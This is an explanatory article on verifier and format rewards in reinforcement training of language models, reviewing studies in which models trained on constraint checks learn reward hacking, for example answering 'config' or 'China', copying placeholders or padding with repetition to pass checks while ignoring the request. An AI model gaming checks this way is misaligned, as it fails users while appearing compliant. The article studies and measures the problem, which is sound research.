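# Side effects of format and verifier rewards in language model reinforcement training

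## What are format rewards and verifier rewards?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers apply it to language models late in training, once the models can write fluently and respond to instructions. For some tasks, a short program can compute the score. It might compare the number at the end of a maths solution with the known answer, count words, or test whether the output is valid JSON, a standard text format for structured data. Such a program is called a verifier, and a reward computed from its result is a verifier reward. A format reward is a verifier reward for the form of a response, such as its tags, sections or JSON syntax. Verifiers cost almost nothing to run and return the same result every time, which human raters may not. But each verifier measures only one property, so a model can learn to pass more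 checks while the rest of its answer gets worse, for example by becoming shorter, more uniform and less informative.

### A kettle and a ban on commas

Suppose a user asks a model to explain how to descale a kettle and adds one condition: use no commas. A full answer might read:

Fill the kettle halfway with equal parts white vinegar and water. Let it stand for an hour so the acid can loosen the limescale. Boil it once, pour the liquid away, and rinse the kettle well. Then boil and discard fresh water twice, or your tea will taste of vinegar. For a thick crust, repeat the whole process or use citric acid. Unplug the kettle before you scrub anything inside it.

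A much shorter one might read:

> Boil vinegar then rinse.

A verifier for this condition searches each text for a comma, finds none, and returns two passes.

The request, or the task the user wants done, is to explain descaling. The constraint, a condition the response must also meet, is the ban on commas. The proportions, the hour's wait, the boils with fresh water and the warning about the plug are optional content, which means the reward does not check for them. A good response would still include them, and someone descaling a kettle needs most of them.

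The two answers tie on constraint satisfaction, which is the share of responses that pass the constraint verifiers, but they differ widely in response quality, which is how well a response answers the request. Researchers usually measure response quality with another language model as judge. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each response and its request without the constraint, and had it return a score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity.

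A judge that receives only the request also lowers a response's score for damage that the constraint made unavoidable. A comma ban barely harms an explanation, but a rule that each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet, which Pyatkin and colleagues also test, would ruin any guide to descaling. A low score alone therefore does not show that training caused the harm.

Answers like the four-word one do occur. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request with one constraint, that the response include exactly five numbers. It returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and passed. Three judge models rated that response 2.00 on average. Without the constraint, the model answered the same request with a proper explanation and scored 9.33.

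### What the programs check

Verifiers in language model training check the final answer, the form of the response, or a constraint that someone has appended to the request.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes typical checks on final answers. For maths, the model must put its result in a set place, such as a box, and a program compares it with the known solution. For competition programming, software compiles the code and runs it against prepared test cases. Neither check covers the reasoning that leads to the answer. The maths check can also depend on format, since a correct number outside the box may count as wrong.

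DeepSeek combined this with a format reward for enclosing the reasoning in a pair of tags, and gave the two rewards equal weight. Other developers make the format term much smaller. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), a correct answer earns 1.0 and good formatting adds 0.1, even if the answer is wrong. Adding reward terms to guide learning towards the main goal is called reward shaping. Most of these terms are pass or fail, but DeepSeek also rewarded its model for keeping to one language, based on the proportion of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language.

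Constraints appended to a prompt can overlap with format requirements, since a user can ask for JSON just as a developer can require it. In practice, a format reward usually applies the same test to every prompt, whereas appended constraints change from prompt to prompt and each type needs its own verifier.

### IFEval, IFBench and IFTrain

Much of the research on constraints relies on one test set, or benchmark, called IFEval. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built it from constraints that a simple program can check, because people disagree about when a text has obeyed an instruction such as "write with a funny tone". They attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to each base prompt, used a language model to find illogical combinations and vary the wording, then checked and edited the prompts by hand. One of the 25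 constraint types is "no commas". A prompt in the documentation page *IFEval* combines it with a word count and a requirement for at least three highlighted sections.

By 2025, even small models, with as few as two billion parameters, were scoring above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that models had overfitted to its 25 constraint types, learning those particular constraints rather than the general skill. They wrote 58 new types for a second benchmark, IFBench, and attached most of them to held-out prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Human annotators checked that each constraint suited its prompt. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. For training, the team wrote a separate set of 29 types, IFTrain, so that IFBench would still test unfamiliar constraints.

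| | IFEval | IFBench | IFTrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | testing | testing on unfamiliar constraints | training |
| Constraint types | 25 | 58 | 29 |
| Prompts | 541 | 300 | no fixed set |
| Sample constraints | no commas; at least a given number of words; entire output in JSON; a set closing phrase | two statements for every question; each word on a new line; at least ten palindromes | no full stops; no word used twice; every word in square brackets |

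Pyatkin and colleagues made training prompts by appending constraints from IFTrain and IFEval to instructions from an existing public dataset, using up to six constraints per prompt in some runs. They kept a list of pairs of contradictory constraints so that no prompt would be impossible to satisfy. Most of their experiments used between 60,000 and 100,000 prompts.

A few constraints in these sets cancel the request. One type in IFTrain requires the model to repeat the request word for word without answering it, so a judge given the request but not the constraint would rate an obedient response badly. Short responses can also be good. One IFEval prompt asks for the builder, place and year of the first artificial ice rink in under 487 words, and the sample response gives all three facts in a single line.

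Both benchmarks have two ways of scoring. Strict scoring runs the verifier on the response exactly as the model wrote it, which unfairly fails some responses. For example, if a user asks for an email that ends with a certain postscript and the model puts the postscript in bold, the asterisks used for bolding break the match. Loose scoring in IFEval therefore checks eight versions of the response: the original and those made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. The response passes if any version does. A kettle answer with the opening line "Sure, here is how:" fails the comma ban under strict scoring but passes under loose scoring if the rest has no commas. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that loose scoring can also pass responses that break an instruction. For example, a response that exceeds a word limit can pass if deleting a line brings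 it under the limit.

Scores also depend on whether they are calculated by prompt or by constraint. A response that meets two of its three constraints counts as a failure by prompt and as two successes out of three by constraint. In Zhou and colleagues' first tests, GPT-4 scored 76.9% by prompt and 83.6% by constraint under strict scoring, and 79.3% and 85.4% under loose scoring. The constraint satisfaction that Yoon and colleagues report on IFBench is the loose score by prompt.

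### Turning a check into training

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the general method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tülu 3*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model (a second neural network trained on people's preferences) scores each response. RLVR replaces the reward model with verifiers. Earlier work had done this only for mathematics. Tülu 3, a family of openly documented models, extended it to instructions with IFEval-style constraints, which made up half of its 29,946 RLVR prompts. The other half were maths problems.

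In this vocabulary the model in training is the policy, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy during training. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement training. RLVR then looks for the policy $\pi_\theta$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

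Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a rollout and $v$ the verifier reward, which in Tülu 3 is 10 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The second term is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving its distribution away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

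Suppose, as an invented example, that the reference policy gave the four-word kettle answer one time in a thousand and the trained policy gives it half the time. The answer has become 500 times as probable, and the natural logarithm of 500 is about 6.2. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value in the final run of the smallest Tülu 3 model, the penalty for that answer is about 0.3, against a reward of 10. A penalty that small does not stop the policy from moving a long way towards an answer that passes.

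Later projects often constrain the policy even less. For *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek set the penalty coefficient to 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many reasoning projects now turn the penalty off.

Pyatkin and colleagues introduced IF-RLVR, which applies RLVR to instruction following. When a prompt has several constraints, Yoon and colleagues reward the fraction that the response satisfies, so meeting two out of three gives a reward of 0.67. Pyatkin and colleagues use a weighted sum, which has the same effect. Neither formula measures how well the response answers the request itself.

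### Policy gradients and GRPO

A verifier's result gives an optimiser no slope to follow. A text either contains a comma or it does not, and no small change to the model's parameters makes the text contain slightly less of one. Policy-gradient methods get round this by working on probabilities instead. They sample a rollout, score it, and then adjust the parameters so that the tokens in it (the words and word fragments from which the model builds text) become more or less likely. In symbols, the update is proportional to

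$$A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes the rollout $y$ more likely. $A$ is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse the rollout scored than a baseline. The update makes the rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the advantage's magnitude sets the size of the step. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, as Lambert explains, but it reduces noise, which is a problem when most rewards are exactly 0 or 1.

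The methods differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Tülu 3 used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains an additional network to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does away with that network and compares rollouts for the same prompt with one another. It works as follows:

1. Sample a group of rollouts for one prompt. DeepSeekMath used 64, DeepSeek-R1 used 16, and Yoon and colleagues used 8.
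2. Score each rollout.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is that rollout's advantage.
4. Give every token in the rollout that same advantage.
5. Update the policy, with a cap on how much credit the objective gives for changing any token's probability in one go. The KL penalty enters here as a separate term and does not affect the advantages.

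(The original formula also divides by the length of each rollout, which has effects of its own on how long answers become.)

Take the kettle prompt with a group of eight. Three rollouts contain no comma and score 1, and the other five score 0. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each pass therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each failure has (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the standard deviation gives +1.21 and −0.72.)

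Suppose one of the three passing rollouts is the full answer and another is "Boil vinegar then rinse." Both get +1.29, which applies to every token in each answer, including the full answer's warning about the plug. A superb guide to descaling with one comma gets −0.77, the same as a page of gibberish with a comma.

The advantages also depend on how rare a pass is. If only one rollout in the eight passes, its advantage rises to about +2.65, so the update strongly reinforces whatever that rollout did. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that leaves such groups out because they carry no signal. In the kettle example, once every rollout avoids commas, the reward on that prompt no longer pushes the policy in any direction, whether the answers by then are full or four words long.

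### Direct preference optimisation

A verifier can also supply data for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which involves no sampling during training. DPO (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses fixed pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. It trains the policy to raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference policy. To apply DPO to constraints, Pyatkin and colleagues chose responses that satisfied every constraint and rejected responses that broke at least one.

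### Names for the failure

Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving what its designers wanted it to measure. Specification gaming is another name for it that emphasises a loophole in the written goal, while over-optimisation emphasises training past the point where the measure is a fair guide. Lambert and colleagues use "over-optimisation" for runs in which a weaker KL penalty let the policy drift and its average score across benchmarks fell. Writers on verifier rewards do not clearly distinguish these terms. Pyatkin and colleagues discuss models that prioritise the constraint over the request as a case of reward hacking, and add that one could also call it over-optimisation. Here "reward hacking" covers all of these. The term implies no intent on the model's part. A policy may end up giving four-word answers about kettles only because some early rollouts were short, happened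 to contain no commas, and received a reward of +1.29.

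## What happened in experiments that rewarded only the constraints?

A reward that gives the same score to a full guide to descaling and to "Boil vinegar then rinse" doesn't train a policy to keep writing full guides. Four research teams published training runs in 2025 and 2026 that provide evidence on whether policies then stop writing them. In all four teams' runs, the trained models passed more checks but did worse on at least one measure of the rest of the answer. The constraint-only results below all come from small models, with no more than about eight billion parameters.

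### An early warning from Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues had already run into the problem in 2024 while building Tülu 3. They trained their released model on maths and constraints together, but they also ran PPO on the 14,973 constraint prompts alone, starting from a checkpoint that had already gone through DPO. They tried four strengths of KL penalty, from 0.1 down to 0.01. Reward and IFEval scores rose together during training. But when the team read the responses, they found what they called "interesting overoptimized outputs" in some of the runs that had moved further from the reference policy. They printed samples but gave no count. Their figures on over-optimisation come from runs on grade-school maths problems.

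Some 8B runs reached 84.8% on IFEval, but those models tended to do worse elsewhere. The released version scored 82.4%, up from 81.1% before reinforcement training. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares a model's answers to everyday requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo, went from 33.5% to 34.5%. So a small amount of constraint reward, combined with maths training, a KL penalty and a careful choice of checkpoint, did no visible damage to ordinary answers. The later studies put much more emphasis on constraints.

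### Scores before and after

Pyatkin and colleagues took the 8B Tülu 3 model after DPO and trained it with GRPO, rewarding only the constraints and sampling 16 rollouts per prompt. They then evaluated it on the two constraint benchmarks and on four tests of other abilities.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (everyday requests) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
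| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BBH (hard reasoning problems) | 68.7 | 68.9 |

The gain on IFEval is about eight times that of the released Tülu 3 model, but this time the AlpacaEval 2 score fell by more than a third. The scores in the last three rows hardly change. All three tests are graded on a single correct answer, regardless of how much else the response contains, so a model can keep its scores on them while its open-ended answers get worse. Training seems to have changed what the policy writes while leaving most of its knowledge intact.

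(The same paper lists an AlpacaEval 2 score of 1.1 for a Qwen2.5 7B model after constraint training. That policy started as a raw base model with no training in conversation, so its score is no measure of what the constraints cost.)

Pyatkin and colleagues' judge, GPT-4.1, also gave higher ratings to the model from before the training, on both IFEval and IFBench prompts.

Yoon and colleagues ran the same kind of training on five model settings as a baseline for their own repaired reward. The settings were Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without a thinking mode in which the model writes out reasoning before it answers, and the Tülu 3 model that Pyatkin and colleagues had used. The training set held 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each, and most runs went through it four times. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93% across the five settings.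 Average response quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96, with a drop in every setting.

They also measured how far the responses had strayed from the request by giving the original model the request without the constraint and computing the probability it assigned to each token of the constrained response. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average log-probability was −1.50 before training and −5.91 after it, which means the probability of a typical token fell from about 22% to about 0.3%. A constraint makes any response less likely as an answer to the bare request, but the responses from before training had faced the same constraints, so the drop came from the training.

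Yoon and colleagues sorted the IFBench results by type of constraint and found that quality fell most on word-level constraints, which restrict the choice of individual words. The untrained models had struggled most with these constraints, which left the most reward to gain, and satisfaction rose most on them. Pyatkin and colleagues also found the largest gain on word constraints. Their Tülu 3 policy went from 7.0% to 48.1% on these, but only from 45.3% to 53.1% on counting.

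### Shorter answers

On word-level constraints, responses became much shorter as their quality fell. For Qwen3-1.7B without thinking, the average response across all of IFBench shrank from 485 tokens to 152, while constraint satisfaction rose from 22.22% to 41.44% and quality fell from 3.98 to 2.16.

In one example, the prompt asked the model to explain relativistic speed and end every sentence with an emoji. Before training, the model wrote ten sentences, some of them repetitive, about time dilation, length contraction and the speed of light as a limit. It then added, "Every sentence ends with an emoji." After training, it replaced the explanation with a one-line definition, followed by the same sentence about emojis. The judge gave the first response a 5 and the second a 2.

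Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, tracked the shrinkage in response length during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on IFTrain, as a comparison for their own training set. A response earned 1.0 if it met every constraint and 1/256 if it missed any, which is stricter than rewarding the fraction of constraints satisfied. Every ten steps, they sampled 200 responses to held-out prompts and recorded the median length.

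| Training step | Median length | Responses that scored at least 0.8 in fewer than 30 words |
|---|---|---|
| start | 114 words | |
| 180 | 28.5 words | 28.5% |
| 390 | 18 words | 38% |

With this reward, any response that scores at least 0.8 has met all its constraints. One prompt asked for a chapter of alternate history about the Chinese revolution of 1911, with no word used more than four times. The response "China" scored at least 0.8.

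At step 180, at least a fifth of the held-out responses were under 30 words and still broke a constraint. The median length was 28.5 words, so at least half the responses had fewer than 30, but only 28.5% were both that short and successful (the two figures match by coincidence). The reward therefore cannot have been 1.0 for every held-out response, although Goldstein and colleagues describe it as saturated at 1.0 by that step. The policy had become more or less uniformly brief, whether or not brevity earned a reward, and some of the brief answers happened to pass.

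On outside benchmarks, the same model gained 5.2 points on IFEval and 16.0 on IFBench. It lost 1.8 points on AdvancedIF, where a judge marks responses against criteria written by experts, and 0.8 on ComplexBench, where a judge also does most of the marking. These losses are small compared with the collapse in length, and small enough that repeated runs would be needed to confirm them. The model gained 2.8 points on LIFT-Bench, the team's own test of writing documents from an outline, even though that test scores content as well as form. Some of that gain could come from the checkable constraints in LIFT-Bench. Still, the result suggests that a model that answers "China" to one sort of prompt can write at length when the prompt lays out each section.

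### Long answers with nothing in them

Short answers are common because most of these constraints are easier to satisfy in a short text. A one-word answer cannot repeat a word too often or misplace a comma. When a constraint requires a long answer, the policy pads it with any text that passes the checks.

Pyatkin and colleagues print an example in which a user asks what price cut would give a flower shop the highest daily profit. The shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and would sell 25 more for every yuan it takes off the price. The user also asks the model to use the word "interview" at least five times, write at least 972 words, include the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", and highlight at least six sections. The problem takes a few lines of algebra to solve (the answer is a cut of 19.6 yuan, for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan). The model just repeats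 the five required words in bold and doesn't attempt the problem.

Goldstein and colleagues found a similar case in their run. A prompt asked how many solutions an equation has and required quotations nested at least three levels deep. The response earned the full reward with a string of quotation marks around ascending numbers that went past 400. By step 390, the model was also producing empty section headers and long repetitions of a single phrase.

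These cases affect how to interpret the length figures. A falling word count is a convenient warning sign, but a policy trained on prompts that often set a minimum length could keep its average length steady while its answers lost substance.

### Trap instructions

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDecorator*, looked for the empty answers directly. Reading the outputs of their own training runs, they noticed four habits, which they call exploit patterns:

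- **Format markers.** The response copies a placeholder instead of filling it in. Asked for a title in double angle brackets, the model returns the brackets with the word "title" inside.
- **List format.** The response has the right number of list entries, but the entries are dummies, such as one that begins "bullet 2".
- **Repetition.** The response meets a required count by repeating a letter or word, as in "p p p".
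- **Structural delimiters.** The response copies section markers and puts nothing of substance between them.

Several side effects can occur at once. One prompt included a review of a permanently closed restaurant and asked whether the sentiment was positive or negative. The answer had to be in capitals, with at least two italicised parts and fewer than three uses of the letter "y". A policy trained without a check on the user's intent replied, "IT IS *ITALIC TEXT* OF *TEXT* IS SO *TEXT* OF THE DAY". This meets all three constraints but doesn't answer the question.

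To measure how often this happens, the team wrote trap instructions, which they call trip wires. Each trap is a prompt that invites one of the shortcuts, and each comes with a set of detectors for the shortcuts it might trigger. The resulting score is the macro hack rate:

$$\mathrm{MHR}(\pi_\theta) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{I \in T} \mathbf{1}\Big[\bigvee_{d \in D_I} d\big(I, R_{\pi_\theta}(I)\big)\Big]$$

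$T$ is the set of traps, $R_{\pi_\theta}(I)$ is the policy's response to trap $I$, and $D_I$ is the set of detectors for that trap. The large "or" sign means that a response counts once if it matches one or more detectors, so the rate is the share of traps with a matching response. The rate is never used in the reward, because a policy trained against the detectors could learn to evade them.

The team applied this measure to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct during GRPO training on 3,625 prompts. To make the prompts hard but possible, they selected ones that a 32B model passed in one to four of eight attempts. In the run closest to pure constraint training, only scripts computed the reward, with no language model judging style or intent and no KL penalty. The hack rate in that run peaked at 0.6574, meaning the model fell for about two-thirds of the traps. Restoring a language model to judge softer criteria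 such as style lowered the rate only slightly, and without a check on intent the rate stayed high even with a KL penalty.

A policy trained without the intent check scored 90.0% on IFEval, so the benchmark did not reveal the problem. The hack rate of 0.6574 was measured on traps designed to provoke shortcuts, so it does not estimate how often the policy would fail an ordinary user. The detectors also recognise only the patterns that someone specified, so they could miss an answer like "China", which copies no placeholder and repeats nothing.

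### Did the constraints force the losses?

Some constraints make a good answer impossible. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of asking for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word. Many models would write the recipe and break the rule, whereas a model trained on constraints tends to follow the rule even if that ruins the recipe. Since the judge sees only the request, the falling ratings may only reflect that models have started to obey difficult instructions.

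*SciIF* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for following instructions in scientific problems, also checks how verifier-based training changed Qwen3-8B. The model passed 450 of IFEval's 541 prompts after training, up from 435. The 48 newly passed prompts clustered in constraints that penalise extra "helpful" text and require exact control of form. For example, when a user wants the entire output in JSON, leaving out a friendly introduction makes the response both shorter and better.

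But the AlpacaEval 2 result does not fit this explanation. Its prompts are everyday requests with no IFTrain or IFEval constraints appended, and the Tülu 3 policy still lost 12.2 points. What the policy learned from constrained prompts also affected its responses to requests where no constraint prevented a full answer.

Yoon and colleagues ran a more direct test. They grouped the IFBench prompts by whether the model passed the verifier before and after training. Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points on prompts where the model failed before training and passed after. Some of that drop could come from obeying a constraint that the model used to ignore. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model passed both times. The original responses to those prompts had already met the constraint and scored better, so the model could produce a better passing answer.

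One prompt in this group asked for an explanation of a Python function, with no word repeated more than five times. The original model explained in three sentences that the function builds a configuration class from another function's parameters. After training, the model answered only "config". Both answers met the constraint, but the first scored 7 and the second scored 1.

The 1.26 points cover only a minority of prompts, probably the easier ones, since the untrained models passed only about 27% of the time. It is unclear how much of the 2.05 points was avoidable on the newly passed prompts, but individual cases suggest that a good deal was. One user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads as a list, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The original model gave the definitions but omitted the markers. The trained model used the markers and listed the four names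 but left out the definitions, even though the constraint allowed them.

The averages also imply that responses that still broke a constraint after training got worse. Overall quality fell by 1.55 points. Passing responses make up 45% of the total, so even if every one of them had lost the full 2.05 points, they would account for only 0.92 points of the drop. The other 55% must have lost more than a point each on average, though this estimate is rough because it combines averages over five settings. Together with the short failures in Goldstein and colleagues' run, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that models sacrifice content for compliance only when a constraint forces them to.

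### Do the judges just prefer long answers?

Language models used as judges often give longer responses higher scores. If training shortens answers, a judge with this bias would give them lower scores even when they serve the user well. Some of the studies are more exposed to this bias than others.

| Measure | Constraints in the prompt | Guard against a preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 in Pyatkin and colleagues | none appended | statistical correction for length |
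| GPT-4.1 ratings in Pyatkin and colleagues | yes, but the judge does not see them | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol ratings in Yoon and colleagues | yes, but the judge does not see them | none |
| AdvancedIF and ComplexBench in Goldstein and colleagues | yes, and they count towards the score | separate verdicts on individual requirements |
| Hack rate in Guo and colleagues | yes, as bait | fixed patterns in place of an overall rating |

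AlpacaEval 2 again gives the best evidence. Lambert and colleagues used a version that corrects the win rate so that longer answers don't gain an unfair advantage. Pyatkin and colleagues report the same 33.5 for the same starting model, so their figure of 21.3 almost certainly includes the correction too. No statistical correction is perfect when answers become extremely short, but a drop from 33.5 to 21.3 is hard to explain by length alone.

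The ratings in Yoon and colleagues are easier to dispute. Their instructions to the judge, which follow those of Pyatkin and colleagues, list depth as a criterion and ask whether the response covers the topic "thoroughly, with sufficient detail". That wording puts short answers at a disadvantage, but the judge did not simply reward length. In one variant of the reward, which the team tried as a fix and rejected, Qwen3-1.7B became repetitive and its responses grew to 1,677 tokens on average. The judge gave them 1.91, below the 2.16 it gave to the 152-token responses from constraint-only training. This comparison doesn't show whether the judge would also underrate a short answer that was complete. If it would, part of the 1.55-point fall is an artefact.

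The hack rate doesn't have this problem, because a copied placeholder is a failure at any length. The objection is also weak for answers such as "config" or "China", which no reasonable reader would call concise.

### Model size and thinking mode

A larger model might be able to satisfy a constraint and answer the request at once, where a small one has to trade one off against the other. The five settings in Yoon and colleagues provide limited evidence on this. Besides IFBench, the team tested each model on AdvancedIF, ComplexBench and FollowBench, which together yield nine scores per model. Constraint-only training improved 14 of the 45 scores.

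| Setting | Scores that improved, out of 9 | ComplexBench score for usefulness and factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 51.09 → 40.93 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 3 | 54.86 → 50.91 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 60.31 → 52.64 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 6 | 63.27 → 62.60 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 2 | 58.89 → 49.99 |

Within the Qwen3 family, usefulness fell less in the larger model and in thinking mode. For Qwen3-4B with thinking, the loss was no larger than the variation between evaluation runs, and its overall pass rate on AdvancedIF rose from 41.13% to 44.61%. But Tülu 3 8B, the largest of the five models, did nearly as badly as the smallest, so parameter count alone doesn't explain the results. The thinking runs also used twice the learning rate and allowed responses four times as long, so the comparison between modes doesn't isolate the effect of thinking.

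Two of the teams trained 32B models, but neither paper has a constraint-only result at that size. Goldstein and colleagues used theirs to compare mixtures of their own data, and Guo and colleagues trained theirs with the intent check.

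## Do released and production models show the same pattern?

The runs that lost the most content rewarded small models only for meeting constraints. Developers who plan to release a model also train it on maths, code and conversation, and they can discard a checkpoint that has started to write "config" in place of an explanation. Most of the evidence on their models is observational, because researchers have to compare existing models and cannot control their training. The pattern appears in several of these models, but constraint rewards are rarely the only possible cause.

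### OLMo 3 before and after reinforcement training

The Allen Institute for AI published checkpoints from each training stage of OLMo 3, its family of open models, so anyone can compare a model after DPO with the same model after RLVR. Yoon and colleagues compared three such pairs on IFBench. In all three, the RLVR checkpoint satisfied more constraints but answered the request less well. Its responses were also less probable as answers to the bare request, as in the team's own constraint-only runs.

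Every IFBench prompt has a constraint, so some of the lost quality may come from obeying it. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) also gives scores on AlpacaEval 2, whose prompts have no added constraint. In the table, each arrow runs from the DPO checkpoint to the released model. The Think models, unlike the Instruct models, write out their reasoning before they answer.

| Model | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length |
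|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 Think 7B | 28.3 → 41.6 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
| OLMo 3 Think 32B | 34.4 → 47.6 | 78.6 → 74.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think 32B | 34.4 → 68.1 | 78.6 → 69.1 |
| OLMo 3 Instruct 7B | 29.3 → 32.3 | 43.3 → 40.9 |
| OLMo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 36.3 → 39.7 | 69.7 → 59.8 |

AlpacaEval scores vary by about 1.2 points between runs, so the small rise for the 7B Think model could be noise, but the drops at 32B are too large to be run-to-run variation. The institute made OLMo 3.1 Think 32B by continuing the OLMo 3 Think 32B training run from 750 steps to 2,300. The extra steps raised its IFBench score by 20.5 points and lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score by 5.1 points to 69.1, the same as before DPO.

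These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the constraint reward, because the RLVR stage also trained the models on other tasks. Of the 104,869 prompts for the Think models, 30,186 had constraints, 30,186 were maths problems, 23,110 were coding tasks, and 21,387 were general chat, for which a judge model scored the quality of each answer. Any of these could have changed how the models respond to an everyday request. The 32B Instruct model lost 9.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 while gaining only 3.4 on IFBench, whereas OLMo 3.1 Think lost 9.5 while gaining 33.7. Such similar losses with such different gains suggest that the constraint reward was not the only cause. The Instruct model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 35.2 to 67.8 in the same stage, so the maths training had clearly changed the model considerably.

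During development, the institute also trained two policies from a 7B Think checkpoint that had not yet gone through DPO, one on IFEval-style constraints alone and the other on the full mixture. In the constraint-only run, AlpacaEval scores fell as IFEval scores rose. The mixed run reached similar IFEval scores, and its AlpacaEval scores stayed high. So, at least at 7B, training on the constraint reward alone can lower an OLMo model's AlpacaEval scores, and including the other training data can prevent the drop.

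*Olmo 3* credits the judge's reward for chat with keeping the answers well formed. But a policy trained on the mixture also sees fewer constraint prompts and earned a lower constraint reward during training, so dilution could also explain the result. Judges don't always protect against bad answers, either. *Precision over Diversity* (2026) found that models trained only on program-checked constraints outperformed models trained on a mixture that included softer, judge-scored ones. The judge missed many bad responses, and the policies learned to exploit those misses. Because the study compares the two kinds of training data with each other, it doesn't show whether both made answers emptier.

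### Frontier models with and without a constraint

Yoon and colleagues also tested current frontier models on IFBench. Three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated each response from 1 to 10 as an answer to the request without its constraints, and the team averaged the scores. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to get lower quality ratings.

Yoon and colleagues also gave the models the same requests without the constraints, to check whether weaker models simply answer worse. All the models scored highly. Adding the constraint lowered answer quality, most for the models that satisfied the most constraints. The team notes that models whose developers used reinforcement learning for instruction following tend to fall in this group, and cites the technical reports on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and on DeepSeek-V4.

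Part of this relationship would appear even if no model had learned any bad habits, because a model that ignores the constraint and writes a normal answer loses no points for quality. Suppose every model scores 9 when it ignores a constraint and 7 when it follows one. A model that follows constraints 40% of the time would average 8.2, and one that follows them 80% of the time would average 7.4. The second model looks worse, although the two are equally good at both kinds of answer. Removing this effect would require comparing responses that satisfy the constraint in both models, which Yoon and colleagues did for their own small models but not for the frontier models or OLMo 3.

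The DeepSeek V4 Pro response "No. 0 1 2 3 4," is harder to explain in this way. A response can contain exactly five numbers and still explain almost any topic, and the model had explained this one well without that requirement. However, this is a single case that the team chose as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the model responds like this or that a constraint reward taught it to.

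A rival explanation is that ordinary instruction tuning makes models fragile under constraints. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave seven instruction-tuned models 40 requests, with and without trivial restrictions such as a ban on commas or on the word "the". GPT-4o compared each pair of answers side by side, and its comprehensiveness ratings fell under the restrictions by 17.4% (Mistral 7B) to 48.1% (Qwen2.5 7B). Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.9%. A constraint reward is an unlikely cause of its losses, because the model came out several months before Tülu 3 extended verifier rewards to constraints. The team also tested the base models, which had not been instruction-tuned, in three model families. Llama's base model lost 8% and Mistral's lost 11%, while Qwen's improved by 7%.

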